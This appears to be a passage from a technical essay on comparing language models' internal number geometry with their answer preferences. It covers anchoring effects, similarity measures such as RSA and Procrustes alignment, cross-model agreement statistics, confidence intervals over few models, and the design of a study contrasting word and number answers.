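Suppose the model's own estimate is 27 days with an error of 10, and a colleague whose typical error t is 20 suggests 49. The best combined estimate is 31.4. If the model's error is only 1, the best estimate is 27.05, so a model with an estimate this accurate should hardly change it. A slot machine's number is unrelated to the question, so t is infinite and the number gets zero weight.

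Many anchoring experiments fall between these cases. When someone asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, the number could be a hint, because people seldom ask for comparisons with absurd values. Huang and colleagues found anchoring in GPT-4o on 36.7% of questions with such a comparison, but on only 12.8% of those with an unrelated number. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests had different thresholds and the test for unrelated numbers also counted sufficiently large changes away from the anchor.

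Copying the last number is also usually sensible. A model that has just worked out a result should repeat it as its final answer, and "the answer is X" normally states that result. When Liu let the models write freely, their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning 96–97% of the time. More than 90% of their wrong answers matched it too, as one would expect if the mistake occurred earlier in the reasoning.

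A number in the prompt can spoil a measurement even when it is correct. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) examines tests in which the prompt asks a model to find the errors in a passage and states how many there are. The scoring target is that same count, so a model can get a perfect score by reporting that many errors, whether or not it has found the real ones.

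## Comparing the relation across models

Models differ in the numbers they favour and in the wrong counts they give. Comparing models can show whether these differences correlate with differences in the geometry of their internal representations. However, "cross-model correlation" can mean three quantities, and a high value for one is little evidence of a high value for the others.

| Quantity | What one compares | Each data point is |
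|---|---|---|
| Similarity of geometries | Distances among states in model A and in model B | A pair of items, such as 17 and 18 |
| Agreement of answers | The answers of A and of B | A question |
| Correlation over models | A geometric score and a preference score | A model |

### Measuring the similarity of two geometries

Researchers can't compare the states of two models entry by entry. The vectors may have different lengths, and even if they don't, the hundredth entry in one model has no particular connection to the hundredth in the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. One gives both models the same items, measures the distance between every two items within each model, and correlates the two lists:

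RSA(A, B) = correlation, over all pairs of items i and j, between distance_A(i, j) and distance_B(i, j)

Procrustes alignment tries to move one set of states onto the other. Let X and Y be tables with one row per item, holding the states of models A and B. The method finds the scale s, the rotation or reflection R and the shift t that leave the smallest gap:

disparity = minimum over s, R and t of ‖sXR + t − Y‖²

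The squared double bars stand for the sum of all squared entries. If the vectors have different numbers of entries, one can first reduce both tables to the same number of main directions.

Suppose 17, 18 and 71 lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (4, 0) in model A, and at (5, 5), (5, 7) and (5, 13) in model B. The three distances are 1, 4 and 3 in A and 2, 8 and 6 in B, so the RSA score is a perfect 1. Doubling A's states, rotating them by 90 degrees and adding (5, 5) gives B's states, so the disparity is 0. But a probe that reads the number from the first entry of A's states would return the same value for all three numbers in B.

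Large models can get high similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that, for several common measures, the score between two unrelated sets of states rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors relative to the number of items. Many studies also compare all pairs of layers and report the best match. Two 16-layer models have 256 such pairs and two 32-layer models have 1,024, which gives the deeper models more chances of a high score.

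One correction is to shuffle the items in one model many times and recompute the score each time, repeating any search for the best layers. Only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores counts. With this correction, earlier evidence that text and image models converge on the same overall geometry largely disappeared, but the models still had similar nearest neighbours for each item. The chance level for shared neighbours is low and doesn't depend on the vectors' length. With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours.

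### How much number geometry models share

Štefánik and colleagues applied RSA to the vectors that eight models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families look up for number tokens. In every pair of models, numbers scored higher than a random sample of 1,000 other tokens. The random sample is a useful control because long vectors should affect both scores. The researchers also broke the number vectors down into waves and ranked the waves by strength. All eight models had the same 63 strongest waves. That figure is partly a product of the analysis, since 63 is the size of the largest set on which the models agreed perfectly, but other tokens did not show the same agreement.

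The paper describes number representations as broadly interchangeable. In its test of this claim, a probe from one layer mostly worked on other layers of the same model. Between model families, the evidence is that the representations are arranged similarly, which doesn't show that one model could use another's vectors. Kadlčík and colleagues found an exception to the shared pattern in OLMo 2 32B.

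Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, report very low Procrustes disparities between tasks within the same model. They recorded the states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic and other uses, separately in BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 7B and its maths version. The average disparity between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers. In the maths model, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The numbers therefore keep a similar arrangement across tasks but occupy different parts of the space. Similar results in four models suggest that this happens in each one, but not that the four arrangements match.

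*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) gives an extreme example of two languages using the same space but placing corresponding numbers in different directions within it. A single model learned addition that wraps around at 113, written in two artificial languages. The main directions for the answers overlapped by 0.944 between the languages, compared with about 0.21 for random directions. But decoding one language's answers with the other's output vocabulary gave the right number only 1.1% of the time, barely above the chance level of 0.9%.

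### Measuring whether models agree

For one question, the agreement between two models is the probability that one reply from each gives the same answer:

agreement(A, B) = sum of m_A(a) × m_B(a) over all answers a

Suppose model A gives 17 a probability of 0.9 and 15 a probability of 0.1, while model B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Their replies agree with probability 0.26. Two replies from A agree with probability 0.82 and two from B with probability 0.68, so most of the disagreement comes from a difference between the models rather than from random variation. For factual numbers, one should also report the average difference in value between the models' answers.

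Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured agreement among 105 models with 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each asked eight times. Each answer gets a score in bits that depends on how often the other models gave it:

surprisal(a) = −log₂[ (times the other models gave a + 1) / (number of their answers + number of different answers) ]

If the other 104 models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and there were ten different answers in all, "oak" would score 0.09 bits and a tree that no other model named would score 9.7 bits.

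The models often gave the same answer. When asked for a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Word frequency doesn't explain these favourites. The favourite was also the answer with the highest word frequency in only 14 categories. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourites would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%.

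Parikh's census can't show whether models agree on numbers. It covers categories such as animals, cheeses, philosophers and car brands, and it keeps only the last alphabetic word of each reply, so it would discard a reply of "17". The best available evidence on numbers is Ansari's study, in which tuned models mostly chose 7 from the numbers up to 10 but agreed much less on larger ranges. The two studies don't establish that models agree more on words than on numbers, because they also differ in the number of valid answers and the models tested.

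Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Pairs agreed more often when the models had the same developer or architecture, or were similar in size.

### Whether shared geometry can explain different favourites

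Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are among the model families with similar number vectors, but Ansari found that, when choosing from the numbers up to 30, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B favours 14 and the tuned OLMo 2 7B favours 17. This suggests that the geometry of these vectors alone doesn't determine which numbers a model favours.

The argument would be valid if the geometries were identical, but they are only similar, and a small difference can change the answer when two numbers are nearly tied, as 17 and 15 were in one of Huang and Liu's requests. Also, the evidence for a shared geometry comes from the vectors with which numbers enter the model, whereas the model computes its answer from its state at the end of the prompt. Two models could arrange the number vectors in the same way, while that final state makes 14 the most likely answer in one model and 17 in the other. So the argument makes it unlikely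 that the distances among number vectors determine a model's favourite, but it leaves open whether the position of the final state does.

Comparing a base model with its tuned version would be a better test, because the two share an architecture and most of their training. For example, if OLMo 2 7B's number vectors hardly changed during tuning, they could not explain why its favourite number went from 19 to 17. Researchers could then check how much the last state changed.

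A defender of the geometric explanation could reply that each model has its own output step, so the same geometry can lead to different answers. Suppose the last state is (2, 1) in two models. In model A, the readout rows are (2, 0) for 14 and (1, 1) for 17, so 14 scores 4 and 17 scores 3. If these rows are swapped in model B, 17 gets the higher score.

This is possible in principle. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that in simple networks with two layers, the same internal states can support different functions and different internal states can support the same one. For the latter, let W be the matrix of readout rows and Q any matrix that has an inverse. Multiplying every state h by Q can change the distances between states, but a matching change to the readout leaves all scores as they were:

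(W Q⁻¹)(Q h) = W h

Networks that also have to tolerate random changes to their weights have much less of this freedom, so real models may not use all of it.

Models may also respond differently to similar internal geometry. *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal* (2026) tested a Llama and a Qwen model on maths questions that have no answer. The same questions produced the most unusual internal states in both models, but Llama made up answers or gave partial ones, while Qwen refused. This comparison involves only four questions.

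The reply adds the output step as a second cause, so it doesn't support the claim that geometry alone determines the favourite. The reply is also trivially true at the last layer, where the state and the readout rows together always determine the probabilities. At earlier layers, the "output step" has to include all later computation. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) finds that in Gemma 4 12B, the shared directions that carry the results of sums are at right angles to the readout rows for the digits, so the model has to convert the results before it can write them.

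One could test the reply by moving a state from model A to model B. Researchers would fit a Procrustes alignment between the two models' states on factual questions that both answer correctly. They would then use it to convert A's state for "Give me a number between 1 and 30" and run B's remaining layers on the result. If this produced B's usual most likely answer, the difference between the models' answers would arise in those layers. If it produced A's, the difference would already be present in the state. The researchers would first have to confirm that B answers new factual questions correctly from converted states, and that the conversion shifts log-odds by less than the gap between the two models' most likely answers.

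### Comparing behaviour with geometry inside each model

RSA can also compare a model's geometry with its own behaviour. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given one noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 rounds, so that it appeared with each of the other 4,999 once. In the free-association task, the model listed five words it associated with the noun, and repeated this 126 times. Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if they lead to similar responses.

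The researchers then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' internal states, after subtracting the average state. They used 500,000 pairs of nouns and averaged the results over models, layers and four ways of presenting the noun.

| Compared with the model's internal states | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average internal-state similarity in the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
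| Word vectors from FastText, an older method | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| Word vectors from BERT | 0.11 |

A model's geometry was therefore closer to that of other models than to its own behaviour. The comparison favours the other models, because averaging over seven models and all their layers removes much of the noise, while picking two words out of 16 measures behaviour only coarsely. Behaviour still contained some extra information. In a regression that predicted a model's state similarities for new words, adding both kinds of behaviour to the other predictors raised R² from 0.569 to 0.587.

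Free associations spread over so many words that two nouns rarely share enough responses to compare them, which lowers the correlation even if the states are well organised. If someone repeated this work with numbers, using forced choice for words but free replies for numbers, the lower correlation could look like a difference between words and numbers.

Schiekiera and colleagues didn't test numbers. They also calculated correlations across pairs of words within each model, so their results don't show whether models with a particular geometry tend to have particular preferences.

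### Correlations with one data point per model

To compare the relation across models, one would give each model k a geometric score g(k), such as how tightly its internal states cluster by answer, and a preference score p(k), such as the average log-odds of its top answer over the runner-up. One would then compute the correlation between g and p across models. No published study appears to have done this separately for word answers and number answers.

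The study with the closest design, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026), concerns languages. It measured how much the states for different languages overlap in 21 base models from five families, then fine-tuned each model on English and tested it in other languages. The rank correlation between overlap and test performance ranged from 0.14 to 0.90 across four measures of overlap. Given this range, a researcher who tried several geometric measures and reported only the best could easily find a strong correlation.

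Even a strong correlation is uncertain when there are few models. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r over n independent models comes from Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ log( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

interval for z = z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.7 and n = 8, z is 0.867 and the margin is 0.877, so the interval for z runs from −0.009 to 1.744. Converting back to correlations gives an interval for r from −0.01 to 0.94.

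| Independent models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 8 | −0.01 to 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 |

Models of one family aren't independent, because they share training data, architecture and tokenizer. If there are n models in families of m, and models of the same family correlate by a on the geometric score and by b on the preference score, then as a rough guide:

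effective number of models = n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

With 20 models in families of four and both correlations at 0.8, the effective number of models is about 7. Holmström and colleagues estimate that theirs is closer to five than to 21. To check whether differences between families produced their results, they shuffled the performance scores only among models of the same family. The measure with a correlation of 0.90 still did better than chance (p = 0.014), but another measure, with a correlation of 0.84, no longer did (p = 0.40).

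A pattern found across many models can also come from just one of them. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one model, Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers should therefore repeat the analysis, leaving out each model and each model family in turn.

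Comparing pairs of models doesn't get around the small sample. Eight models form 28 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent, because each model appears in seven of them. A valid test of whether pairs with more similar geometries also agree more on answers therefore has to shuffle the models.

### How model size can produce a correlation

Larger models may have both more distinct answer clusters and stronger preferences, even if neither affects the other. If both scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of model size and no other connection, their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the observed correlation is 0.70, the partial correlation formula that Takagi and colleagues used for their probes gives (0.70 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.17, after controlling for size.

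Larger models can also get higher geometric scores as an artifact of the measurement, because they usually have more layers to search and vectors with more dimensions. Controlling for the number of parameters doesn't fully remove this effect, since models of the same size can differ in width and depth, so the scores also need the shuffling correction.

Capability is another variable to control for, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they know. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a method for applying several controls at once. The method is to replace every variable with its ranks, regress both scores on the controls, and correlate the residuals. Each control leaves less data for estimating the correlation, so a comparison of eight models can include one or two controls at most.

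### A study that would compare words and numbers

The questions should be about the same people, for example "What country was this person a citizen of?" and "In what year was this person born?" Rana's questions could supply the countries. Both sets should have the same number of possible answers, the same number of questions per answer, and the same prompt format. The researchers would also have to match the two sets on how often the models answer correctly, since birth years are probably harder to recall than countries.

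Researchers should analyse arithmetic and factual questions separately, because pooling them can make a model's internal states seem more predictive of its accuracy than they are. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), the position of a question's internal state seemed to predict whether Pythia, a small open model, would answer it correctly. Neighbouring questions had the same outcome 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. But Pythia got all 24 arithmetic questions wrong and 21 of the 24 factual questions right, so the position could predict the outcome just by reflecting the type of question. Among the factual questions alone, neighbours had the same outcome 83% of the time, against 77% by chance.

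For each model and each type of answer, the researchers would compute the geometric score from half of the people and the preference score from the other half, so that unusual questions can't affect both. They would set the layer in advance as a fraction of the model's depth. When the answer is a year, they would score the complete number rather than its first token. They would then calculate the correlation between the two scores across models, once for words and once for numbers, and estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two correlations by repeatedly drawing whole model families at random.

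That difference would be hard to measure. *WMIP* (2026) compared how well two short tests predicted 18 models' results on a tool-use benchmark. The correlations were 0.72 and 0.45, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.09 to 0.66. If the true correlations were 0.7 for words and 0.4 for numbers, and the two estimates were independent, a study would need about 80 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same models for both types of answer could lower this number, but there are probably far fewer than 80 independent families of open models.

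A different calculation needs far fewer models. Within each model, one can measure how well a probe's predicted log-odds between two answers correlate with the measured log-odds over hundreds of new questions. Doing this separately for word answers and number answers gives two correlations per model, and the difference between them can be averaged across models. If the differences averaged 0.15 over eight independent models, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.23. This would show whether internal states track preferences better for one type of answer than the other, but not whether models with tighter clusters have stronger preferences.
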